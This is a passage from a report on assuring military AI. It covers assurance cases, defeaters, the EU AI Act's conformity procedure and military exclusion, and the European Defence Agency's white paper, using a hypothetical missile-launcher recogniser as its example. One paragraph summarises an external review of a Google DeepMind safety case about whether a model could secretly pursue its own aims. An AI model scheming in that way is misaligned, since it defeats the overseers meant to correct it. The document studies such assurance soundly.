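A system counts as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. That judgement depends on who the stakeholders are and what standard they apply, but the framework sets no acceptable level of performance or risk and assigns no roles. The developer establishes the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, so a buyer needs to examine those criteria as well as the results. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can use the process, and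 leave templates and examples to later work.

### Breaking a claim down

Hawkins summarises the safety engineer Tim Kelly's six-step method. The developer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it and states the strategy's assumptions. The strategy produces smaller claims, and the developer repeats the steps on each until a piece of evidence can support it directly. In the example, the claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The strategy divides the claim into separate claims about each hazard, such as low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and works only if the list of hazards is complete.

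One claim about the recogniser might be that it will seldom lead to a strike on an ambulance. Such a strike happens only if the recogniser raises an alarm, an analyst accepts it and somebody fires on the location. The developer could therefore claim that alarms on ambulances are rare and that analysts reject most of them. Error-free trials on enough independent scenes would support the claim that alarms are rare, and trials with analysts would support the claim that most are rejected.

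If the recogniser mistakes one ambulance in 1,000 for a launcher and analysts accept one wrong alarm in ten, multiplying the two gives a combined error rate of one ambulance in 10,000. This assumes that analysts reject misidentified ambulances as often as they reject other wrong alarms. But the analysts' figure may come from wrong alarms on barns and lorries, and an ambulance that looks enough like a launcher for the software to misidentify it may also mislead an analyst. If analysts accept every such ambulance, the rate is one in 1,000. The developer should state the assumption so that a reviewer can ask for trials in which analysts see the ambulances that the software misidentified.

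Hawkins recommends keeping this chain of events separate from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as a record that somebody checked the test pictures' labels. When developers mix the two, the argument gets so long that readers lose sight of the risk.

### A small case for the recogniser

The top claim could be that, on the reconnaissance flights the air force plans, the recogniser helps analysts to find missile batteries without unacceptable risk to civilians or aircrew. It might rest on four sub-claims:

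| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD, the recogniser meets its detection and false-alarm limits | Trials on enough independent scenes to bound the error rates | The scenes resemble those on real flights, and the fielded version is the one tested |
| Outside the ODD, software flags unfamiliar pictures and sends them to a person | Trials in snow, smoke and other excluded conditions | The software also flags conditions that nobody tried, and analysts have time for the extra pictures |
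| An enemy cannot easily hide a battery or make something else look like one | Flights over disguised mock launchers, and attacks by an independent team | The enemy will find nothing better than the team did |
| Analysts know how often alarms are wrong and do not treat an area without alarms as clear | Trials with typical analysts, a realistic workload and few real batteries | Analysts behave the same way in wartime |

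Resistance to deception is the weakest sub-claim because an enemy can choose a disguise after the trials. The other assumptions mostly concern weather, software versions and the air force's own staff, all of which the air force can check while the recogniser is in service.

The other safeguards would not catch the failure either. The flagging software may treat a launcher under branches as familiar, because its training pictures contain plenty of branches. The analyst receives only alarms and flagged pictures, so a picture of a missed battery never reaches anyone who could correct the mistake. A decoy is less of a problem because it raises an alarm, which gives the analyst a chance to spot it.

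The developer could remove this weakness on paper. The framework's top claim applies only within the system's defined scope. A developer who limited the claim to the recogniser's ODD, which excludes covered batteries, could drop the sub-claim about deception and still present a complete case.

A better sub-claim would state only what the evidence supports, for example that an independent team failed to hide a launcher with any of 20 named disguises. The sub-claim about analysts then matters more, because aircrew are in danger if anyone assumes that a quiet area is safe. Richard and colleagues suggest that, where nobody can produce the evidence, the remaining uncertainty should have a named owner and the approval should expire under stated conditions. The air force might suspend its approval as soon as another source shows a covered launcher that the recogniser missed.

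### Readiness levels

Programme managers often rate a technology's maturity by its technology readiness level, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (actual system proven in operation). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale was made mainly for hardware and does not explicitly account for data quality, transparency or users' trust. An AI model can reach level 7 (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

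Their AI Readiness Framework keeps the idea of stages and adds five criteria. Alignment is whether the system's behaviour fits commanders' intentions and rules, and justified confidence is whether test results support trust in it. The others are governance, data readiness and human readiness. Each of the five criteria is a gate with its own minimum standard. A forerunner, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024), found that hypothetical AI systems with high technology readiness often fell short on these criteria. Because the systems were hypothetical, this result illustrates the framework but does not test it.

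Separate gates are useful because a single grade can hide a serious weakness. If assessors scored each criterion from 1 to 9 and took the average, a recogniser with four 8s and a 3 for data readiness would get the same 7 as one with five 7s. Even a separate score can mislead if it leaves out the operating conditions it applies to. In Browne and Bailey's example, a drone's vision system trained only on summer pictures would have low data readiness for winter operations.

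The gates make a good checklist, but they do not show how the evidence supports the verdict. The gate for justified confidence would have to cover the recogniser's detection rate, its behaviour in snow and its resistance to camouflage, which the assurance case treats separately. Browne and Bailey also do not set pass marks, and they accept that an urgent need might justify fielding a system that only partly meets one criterion, if commanders know about the shortfall. They suggest that the Pentagon could require an "AI safety case" before deployment, so the two approaches can be combined.

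### Confirmation bias

The main objection to assurance cases is that they start from the conclusion. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe tends to collect favourable evidence and overlook the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. Hawkins names the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson as the best-known critic. She also objects to developers who write the case after finishing the design, or only to have a document to file. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

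The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. One of these aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that his review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases".

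The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* reads the inquiry as citing the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved the aircraft. That finding puts the blame on how people did the work. The method is still open to criticism, because it lets a team begin by assuming the system is safe, which makes poor work more likely.

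Wilkinson, replying to Leveson, argues that detailed rules could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology, and that the Piper Alpha inquiry chose safety cases because rules alone would not have worked. This is a reason to use safety cases for learned software too, since it changes quickly and has few detailed rules. But the American framework does little to counter the bias. Its top claim assumes success, and although the framework calls for reviews and a search for risks, none of its listed steps requires anyone to argue against the case.

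### Arguing against the case

One remedy is to have people look for flaws in the case. Engineers call a reason for doubting part of an assurance case a defeater. Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, such as a picture in which the recogniser missed a launcher under netting. Others weaken the link between claim and evidence, such as the discovery that 3,000 test pictures came from only 100 places. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the top claim as unsupported until the team has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also describes the countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. For the recogniser, the countercase might be that the enemy expects drones, branches to hide launchers cost nothing, and nobody has shown that the recogniser finds covered launchers.

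*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters can also suffer from confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (2026) describes "confidence-inflating" defeaters as a common problem and recommends recording why the team raised or dismissed each one, so that reviewers can check the reasoning.

Independent reviewers have less reason to be lenient. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about four person-months on a published safety case from Google DeepMind. The company had argued that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because this would require the stealth of a highly skilled human. The reviewers pointed to accidents that needed no stealth, such as a faulty software update in 2012 that cost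 the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. They also found that the case did not define "severe harm". Outsiders can evidently find real gaps with modest effort, even with little help from the developer, although these reviewers were judging the value of their own work.

They could do this because Google DeepMind had published its case. A military case will often be secret, so the armed force would have to choose reviewers with security clearances and give them access. It should also involve them early, since *Assurance 2.0* notes that outside reviewers mostly arrive towards the end. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), cases hundreds of pages long can lead reviewers to judge the presentation instead of the argument.

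### How well assurance cases work

There is little good evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found that the main study of safety cases' effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews. Few real cases are public, and companies are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare methods. All three work at the University of York, where much of the early research on safety cases took place, so they have no obvious motive to play down the benefits. They add that most safety methods lack such evidence, and that it would be more useful to ask whether safety cases do better than alternatives such as detailed technical standards.

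*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real cases. They most often gained confidence through peer review, defeaters and checklists. They had concerns about methods that calculate a numerical confidence score, and they named extra work and inadequate guidance among the barriers to using any method. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks. The interviews show what practitioners do and believe, but the study did not measure whether their systems were safer.

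Some research supports the concerns about scores. Graydon and Holloway wrote in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Diemert and colleagues report that when Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples, they mostly failed or got implausible answers.

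A single score for the recogniser's case can mislead. If an assessor gives each of the four sub-claims a 95% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is 81%. If the assessor lowers the figure for resistance to deception to 50%, the overall chance falls to 43%. No trial can show whether 95% or 50% is right for that sub-claim, and an official who sees only the overall score cannot tell that it depends on a guess about the enemy.

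## The EU AI Act's assessment procedure and its exclusion of military systems

The American framework leaves developers to work out what an assurance case must show. For civilian systems, the EU has written much of that into law. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) specifies which AI systems need an assessment, what requirements they must meet, who checks them and when they need checking again. Its assessment procedure is the most developed for civilian AI. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, but many defence suppliers also sell to civilians, and governments can borrow from it to design a military procedure.

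The Act places most of the duties on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If the Act covered the missile-battery recogniser, the contractor would be the provider and the air force the deployer.

### Which systems are high-risk

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it sorts uses of AI into four classes. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency requirements, and most other uses are unrestricted. Only high-risk systems need a conformity assessment, as Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025) explain in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*.

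Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the product laws listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment under those laws. Examples include AI in medical devices and lifts. Under Article 6(2), a system is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still document its reasons and register the system.

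The European Commission published draft guidelines on these rules in May 2026. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* says that a provider can't avoid the product route by describing its system in harmless terms. For example, software that makes a gas boiler more efficient is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Whether a system falls under the Annex III list depends on its intended purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* adds that human involvement doesn't affect the classification. Having an analyst check every alarm would therefore not lower the risk class of a system like the recogniser.

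### The requirements

A high-risk system must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15:

| Article | Subject | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable |
| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data for training and testing |
| 11 | Documentation | Write a technical file from which an authority can assess the system |
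| 12 | Logging | Make the system record events automatically |
| 13 | Transparency | Give deployers instructions that include the system's accuracy and known limits |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist over-relying on it, and override or stop it |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate level" of each and protect the system against errors, faults and attacks |

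Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and dealing with incidents.

### Who checks the system

Article 43 determines who does the assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider does it alone, by a procedure called internal control (Annex VI). The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical file against the requirements, then confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system match the file. The ISO/IEC standard's term for this is first-party assessment.

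Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that has fully applied the official standards may choose internal control, but otherwise it must go to a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved (Annex VII). If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. The assessor audits the quality management system and examines the technical file. It can also inspect the training and test data and run its own tests if the provider's tests are inadequate. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters.

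AI in products such as medical devices is assessed using the procedure in the relevant product law, and the same assessment covers the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows official standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps that option only for manufacturers that also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

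A notified body must also be competent in the technology. The amending regulation introduces codes for what each body may assess, with separate codes for systems that process images and video, generative AI, and emerging types such as AI agents. An armed force could use similar codes to choose outside assessors, though competence in image recognition would not qualify a laboratory to judge what an enemy might do to a missile launcher.

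Once the system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) and keeps it for ten years. The provider then affixes the CE mark (Article 48) and registers most Annex III systems in an EU database (Article 49). Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the system while it is in use. Article 46 lets an authority permit a system's use for a limited time before its assessment is complete, in exceptional cases such as a threat to life or public security.

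### When the system changes

Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the requirements, or any change to the system's intended purpose. Systems that continue to learn after release do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and the original assessment covered.

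The exemption is useful only if the provider can predict how retraining will affect performance, and for learned systems it generally cannot. If the contractor retrained the recogniser overnight on pictures of launchers under branches, it could have planned the procedure months earlier and still not know whether the new version mistakes more ambulances for launchers. A cautious assessor would accept a planned change only if the plan included new tests and limits that the retrained version had to meet.

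### Standards and deadlines in late 2026

The Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the European standards organisations. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it fits the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirement unless they find otherwise.

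JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards and is behind schedule. The original deadline was April 2025, but the Commission moved it to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the two organisations decided that a draft could skip its formal vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional measure and says the committee will deal with any comments in the next version. A standard can therefore take effect while known objections are unresolved. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are made.

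By early December 2026, the Official Journal listed one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work and gives no presumption that a particular system is accurate or robust. Other standards are at earlier stages:

- Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development, and lists risk management among the drafts.
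- The comment period on the draft for accuracy and robustness closed in Serbia in January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue.
- iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the planned publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because of these delays and because member states were slow to set up their authorities. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. High-risk systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

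No provider has yet had to complete the high-risk procedure under these rules, so there is no record of how many dangerous systems it stops or how long it takes.

### A robustness requirement without a measure

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness but gives no metric, test or threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that providers cannot tell from this what they must demonstrate. An assessor who agrees that small changes in the input should have little effect on the output still has to know which changes count as small, which outputs matter and how much variation is acceptable, and the answers differ between systems.

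The researchers therefore separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what". The first is the aspect of performance that must stay stable. A video filter for children should put precision first, because blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A system that detects shoplifters may put recall first and tolerate false alerts. "Robustness to what" refers to the disturbances the system must withstand, such as blurred images, new surroundings or deliberate attacks. The right choice depends on the use, the data and the type of model.

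The missile-battery recogniser shows why the first choice matters. Suppose that at dusk it still detects 95% of batteries, but its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 10%. A contractor who measures only detection could call it robust. But on the earlier flight, with 10 batteries among 1,000 objects, the analyst would receive about 99 false alarms instead of 20, and the share of correct alarms would fall from 32% to about 9%.

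Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards will solve the problem. They describe the first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series as highly generic and note that the planned third part covers only neural networks. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, and more specific ones for each field. They also propose a public repository of tests, benchmarks and lessons from providers, so that guidance could change faster than a formal standard.

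Other parts of the Act address some of this criticism. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, so they cannot choose a pass mark after seeing the results. Article 15(3) requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. But the provider still chooses the metrics and thresholds and, under internal control, also judges whether the system meets them. Later developments partly support the paper's prediction. The Serbian catalogue describes the draft on accuracy and robustness as containing high-level horizontal requirements. However, the amending regulation tells the Commission to request standards that combine the AI rules with particular product laws, which is a step towards standards for each field.

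A military version of the repository would need restricted access, since a list of disguises that defeat recognisers would help an enemy. Its managers should not rely on suppliers to choose the tests, because suppliers benefit from easy ones.

### What the military exclusion covers

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. It also covers systems outside the EU whose output is used in the EU solely for these purposes. The 2026 amendments left this paragraph unchanged.

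Recital 24 of the Act gives the reasons for the exclusion. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. Defence policy is also subject to public international law, which the recital calls the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI used in lethal force and other military activities.

The exclusion depends on the purpose, so the same software can be inside the Act for one customer and outside it for another. The recital explains how to treat mixed cases:

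| Case | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A contractor supplies a recogniser to an air force for reconnaissance only | Excluded |
| A contractor sells one system for both military and civilian use | The Act applies and the provider must comply, but armed forces may still use the system for excluded purposes |
| An army adopts a system sold for civilian use, with or without changes | The military use is excluded |
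| An army lends its system to the police or a relief agency, even temporarily | The Act applies to the new use, and the organisation using the system must make sure that it complies |

Not every system covered by the Act is high-risk. Annex III includes border-control systems that detect or identify people, so it would probably cover a version of the recogniser that looked for people. If border guards borrowed the recogniser to look for smugglers' lorries, it would probably fall outside that entry and need no conformity assessment.

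Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the Act's national security exception contradicts earlier EU case law, and that national security is difficult to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. A drone watching an airport for terrorists could arguably serve both. This objection matters most for police and intelligence work. It matters less for the recogniser, because its use over enemy territory is plainly military.

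### A voluntary checklist

Armed forces can also use European civilian guidance without a change in the law. According to recital 7 of the Act, its rules should take account of the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission. In 2020 the group turned these guidelines into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations. Its seven headings are human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

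For the recogniser, such a list would prompt useful discussion of over-reliance by analysts, attacks on the software and responsibility for mistakes. But it has no pass marks, and a team can answer every question without an outsider checking the answers. It is also designed for civilian use, so it has no questions about who may lawfully be attacked or what an enemy will do to defeat the system. An armed force would have to add those questions and attach evidence to the answers.

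### Extending the civilian procedure or building a separate one

The best argument for extending the Act to defence is that its requirements address problems military systems share. Unrepresentative data, missing logs and over-reliance on software are as dangerous in a reconnaissance unit as in a hospital. Suppliers to both markets will have to prepare technical files for civilian customers anyway, and an armed force could ask for the same files. International law governs which attacks are lawful, but it doesn't specify how to split test data or how many scenes a trial needs, so this work is still necessary.

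The exclusion also deprives military buyers of some practical help. If a civilian company turns another firm's general-purpose software into a high-risk system, the amended Article 25 normally obliges the original supplier to provide technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. An armed force that adapts the same software for an excluded purpose has no such right unless it puts one in the contract.

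Deleting the exclusion alone would achieve little, because none of the eight areas in Annex III covers finding military targets, so the recogniser would probably not be high-risk. Lawmakers would have to add a military category. If they put it under the same rule as most of Annex III, the contractor would assess its own system, which would be less independent than the second-party assessment many armed forces already do. Requiring a notified body would add an outside assessor, but it could test the recogniser properly only if it had security clearance, access to firing ranges and knowledge of enemy equipment.

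The civilian rules also don't establish which military risks are acceptable. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a targeting aid is partly meant to help people use force. Lowering the aid's alarm threshold would protect aircrew by detecting more air-defence batteries, but it would also put more ambulances at risk. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the residual risk, but in war the state and its commanders are responsible for that judgement.

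Secrecy is a weaker objection, because the Act already keeps the registration of certain police and border systems non-public. The treaty objection applies only to rules imposed by the EU, and national governments can still adopt similar rules for their own forces.

A separate military procedure that borrows from the Act seems better than an extension of it. The procedure could adopt Articles 9 to 14 with few changes, along with the assessor's right to inspect data and models. The military authority would set its own pass marks and test disturbances in place of Article 15's "appropriate level", and would choose assessors who are independent of both the contractor and the unit that wants the system. The European Defence Agency has taken a separate approach, with its own list of properties for trustworthy military AI.

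The Act does not apply to the recogniser as long as the air force uses it only for military reconnaissance. If a copy of the Act's high-risk procedure did apply, the contractor would have to document its data and tests, log the alarms, state the error rates, design the display to discourage over-reliance, and repeat the assessment after a substantial change. The contractor could still choose whether to test the recogniser on batteries covered with branches.

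## The European Defence Agency's proposal for trustworthy military AI

The AI Act leaves military systems to the member states. In May 2025 the European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on defence, published a white paper on trustworthy military AI that suggests how they might assess such systems. A working group of volunteers wrote the paper, which is offered as "food for thought". Ten of its 16 listed authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA. Three work for the Italian and Romanian defence ministries, and the others for universities or the agency. The white paper is not binding, and the agency expects only parts of it to be used in an update of its action plan on AI. It is best read as a joint view of buyers and suppliers, because companies that helped to write it would have to meet any resulting rules.

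### From a risk to a metric

The proposed procedure starts with the contract, in which a ministry would specify the technical properties it wants. A risk assessment follows and must be finished before the critical design review, where the buyer examines the detailed design. Engineers would build safeguards against the risks into the design and tie each risk to one or more properties with a metric. During acceptance or qualification, testers would use those metrics to measure how well the safeguards work, and the stakeholders would then decide whether to accept the residual risk. The European Defence Agency notes that military AI usually requires a formal transfer of risk from the supplier to the user, because only the state may use force.

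The European Defence Agency lists 45 properties, from accuracy and robustness to sovereignty and sustainability. Readers can use the annexes to trace a risk to its metric. One risk the agency describes is that the data poorly represent the real world, perhaps because the test pictures show only daylight or the camera sits at a different angle in use. The system may then perform badly or behave unpredictably in unusual cases. The agency links this risk to bias, reliability and reproducibility.

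The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) divides reliability into five tests. For the missile-battery recogniser, they might look like this:

| What the test measures | How testers might apply it |
|---|---|
| Performance on data like the training data | New pictures of farmland and open woodland in clear weather |
| Performance on slightly different data | Similar scenes in light haze |
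| Ability to identify very different data | Snow scenes, to see whether the software flags them |
| Quality of confidence estimates | A check that about 90% of objects scored at 0.9 really are batteries |
| Resistance to deliberate attack | Pictures altered to make the network give the wrong answer |

The result of the fourth test holds only for the mix of objects used in testing. If the testers use as many batteries as other vehicles, a score of 0.9 will be far too high on a flight where batteries are rare.

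The agency does not give pass marks or sample sizes for the five tests, or a way to combine the results into a level of residual risk. It therefore does not define a grade for a recogniser that does well on four of them but fails to flag snow. The agency took the tests from an article by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose title is a warning that better reliability metrics may not lead to reliability.

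### Properties that are hard to measure

The European Defence Agency lists no metric for 14 of the 45 properties: self-protection, hardware capacity, autonomy, function gain, certification, predictability, recognition, reusability, sovereignty, sustainability, usability, observability, quality and causality. Some of these are easy enough to measure. Engineers can record a system's energy use, and detection rate is a good metric for recognition. The lack of a metric for predictability is more serious because the agency defines it as the property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about a system's output, and supporting such assumptions is much of the purpose of an assessment before deployment.

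The metrics for other properties would be little help to a tester. For accountability, the agency refers readers to related research. For responsibility, it refers them to transparency, where the advice comes from a blog post on calculating an "AI transparency score". It defines robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of trials could demonstrate. Governability includes the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, but none of the suggested metrics, which include data quality, downtime and satisfaction surveys, directly measures how long an operator takes to do so.

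For model correctness, the agency recommends measuring accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, but even this simple metric can mislead. On the earlier flight with 10 batteries among 1,000 objects, the recogniser has an accuracy of about 98%, while software that never raised an alarm would score 99% despite missing all 10 batteries.

The same annex warns about this problem under another property, data balance, and recommends the F1 score for uneven data. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of batteries detected. The recogniser scores about 0.48 on that flight, and the software that never raises an alarm scores zero. On a test set with equal numbers of batteries and other objects, the same recogniser would score 0.96. A ministry therefore has to specify the test data as well as the metric.

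### The W-shaped lifecycle

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V, with requirements and design down the left arm and the matching tests up the right. For AI, the European Defence Agency adopts a W-shaped model from civil aviation, roughly two Vs side by side. The first V covers work on the host platform, such as a computing cluster, and the second covers work on the target platform, such as the computer on a drone.

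On the host platform, engineers turn the system's requirements into requirements for the AI part, including its ODD. They collect and organise the data, then design and train the model. Testers check properties such as stability, robustness and generalisation, which is the model's accuracy on inputs it did not see in training. On the target platform, engineers divide the AI part into hardware and software items and build each one, using existing aviation standards where they can. Testers check the items separately, then test the integrated system.

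The test covers the "AI constituent", which is the model together with the processing before and after it. In the recogniser, this includes the program that crops the pictures, the network and the alarm threshold. A contractor could not satisfy this requirement by testing the network on pictures cropped by hand, because if the cropping program often cut launchers in half, the system would miss them however good the network was.

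The second half of the W is necessary because engineers often shrink a model to fit the target hardware. They may remove some of its parameters or store them less precisely, and the smaller model may produce different outputs. The agency warns that investigating these discrepancies can take a lot of time and duplicate earlier work.

The W sets the order of the work but not how much evidence is enough at each step. The European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025) adds a ten-level process that runs from basic research to monitoring in service, with each level ending in a review and tests. Military reviewers take part from the early experiments onwards, which could expose an unrealistic requirement before anyone has built much. The annex also describes testing products from Ansys and IABG, two companies whose staff worked on the white paper, which is in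 tension with the agency's own call for product-neutral evaluation.

### The aviation standard behind the W

The agency credits the W to two civil sources. One is a concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, which sets objectives for AI in aviation and is meant to prepare for regulation. EASA has also published results from a two-year project to find concrete ways to meet its objectives for "learning assurance", so the concept paper evidently left some practical questions open.

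The other source is a draft standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two aviation standards bodies created a joint AI committee in 2019 and had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy by August 2025. The draft standard went out for comment that month, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) set a mid-September deadline. EUROCAE then gave a target publication date of 30 June 2026. At the end of July 2026, a copy of the committee's page still listed the standard as a draft, but the page may have been out of date.

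The standard's first edition will cover only offline supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples before it goes into service. That includes the recogniser but would exclude a drone that learned its tactics by trial and reward. EUROCAE planned a separate study of what the standard lacks for such systems, with a target date of June 2027.

Agreement between the white paper and the draft standard is weak evidence that the W works for military systems. Fateh Kaakai of Thales co-wrote the white paper, and EUROCAE also lists him as a chair of the aviation committee. Airliners also operate in more stable conditions than weapons do. Regulators fix an airliner's flight paths and procedures, and its ODD rarely changes without long planning. The European Defence Agency expects a military ODD to change much faster, because an enemy tries to create conditions the system cannot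 handle.

### Requalifying a model overnight

In the European Defence Agency's camouflage example, the air force has one night to retrain and requalify the model, which is not enough time to repeat the whole W-shaped process. The agency concludes that new approaches "need to be invented" and that the approving authorities should help formalise the trade-off between safety and the mission's strategic interest.

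The European Defence Agency proposes incremental qualification, in which developers would test each update in controlled environments, introduce it gradually into live missions and use the results to improve the model. This is sensible for monthly updates, but an update needed by the next morning would leave little time for gradual introduction. The agency also does not specify which tests an urgent update could skip or who could authorise skipping them.

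Some tests are quick to repeat. A computer could run the recogniser on thousands of stored pictures in minutes to check whether the new version still tells ambulances from launchers in familiar conditions. But if engineers reuse the same pictures every night and keep the versions that score well, they gradually fit the model to those pictures, and the test becomes less useful.

Evidence about the new disguise would be much scarcer. Suppose other intelligence shows where 20 covered launchers are, and the engineers train on ten and test on the other ten. If the new version finds all ten, they can be 95% confident only that it detects at least 74% of launchers covered this way. Testing on all 20 and finding every one would raise the figure to 86%, but would leave none for training. Neither result would be enough to show the 95% detection rate that the air force requires. A commander might reasonably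 accept the lower rate for one mission, but the approval should state that rate and expire after the mission.

The white paper is inconsistent about how urgent it is to counter camouflage. One section uses camouflage to justify overnight updates. Another calls tanks painted pink to fool AI "a very remote concern" as long as AI lacks basic abilities, such as driving across country without GPS. The first view seems closer to the needs of an air force that already has a working recogniser.

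### More assurance at runtime

The European Defence Agency expects assurance to rely more on runtime checks for AI, because developers find it harder to gather comprehensive evidence about a learned system in advance. A monitor can check whether the system is still inside its operational design domain (ODD), or whether it satisfies a fixed condition at a given moment. If not, the system can raise an alert, switch to a backup or continue with fewer functions.

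For the recogniser, one condition might be that the drone is flying between 2,000 and 4,000 metres, and another that an object's measured length fits one of the three known types of launcher. If a check failed, the software could stop classifying and send every picture to an analyst.

This is a reasonable way to deal with failures that software can detect, but it means officials know less when they approve the system. They rely on a promise that a monitor will notice unfamiliar conditions and that the response will be adequate, rather than on evidence of how the system performs in those conditions. A monitor can easily check altitude, but it could miss a launcher under branches, just as the flagging software could.

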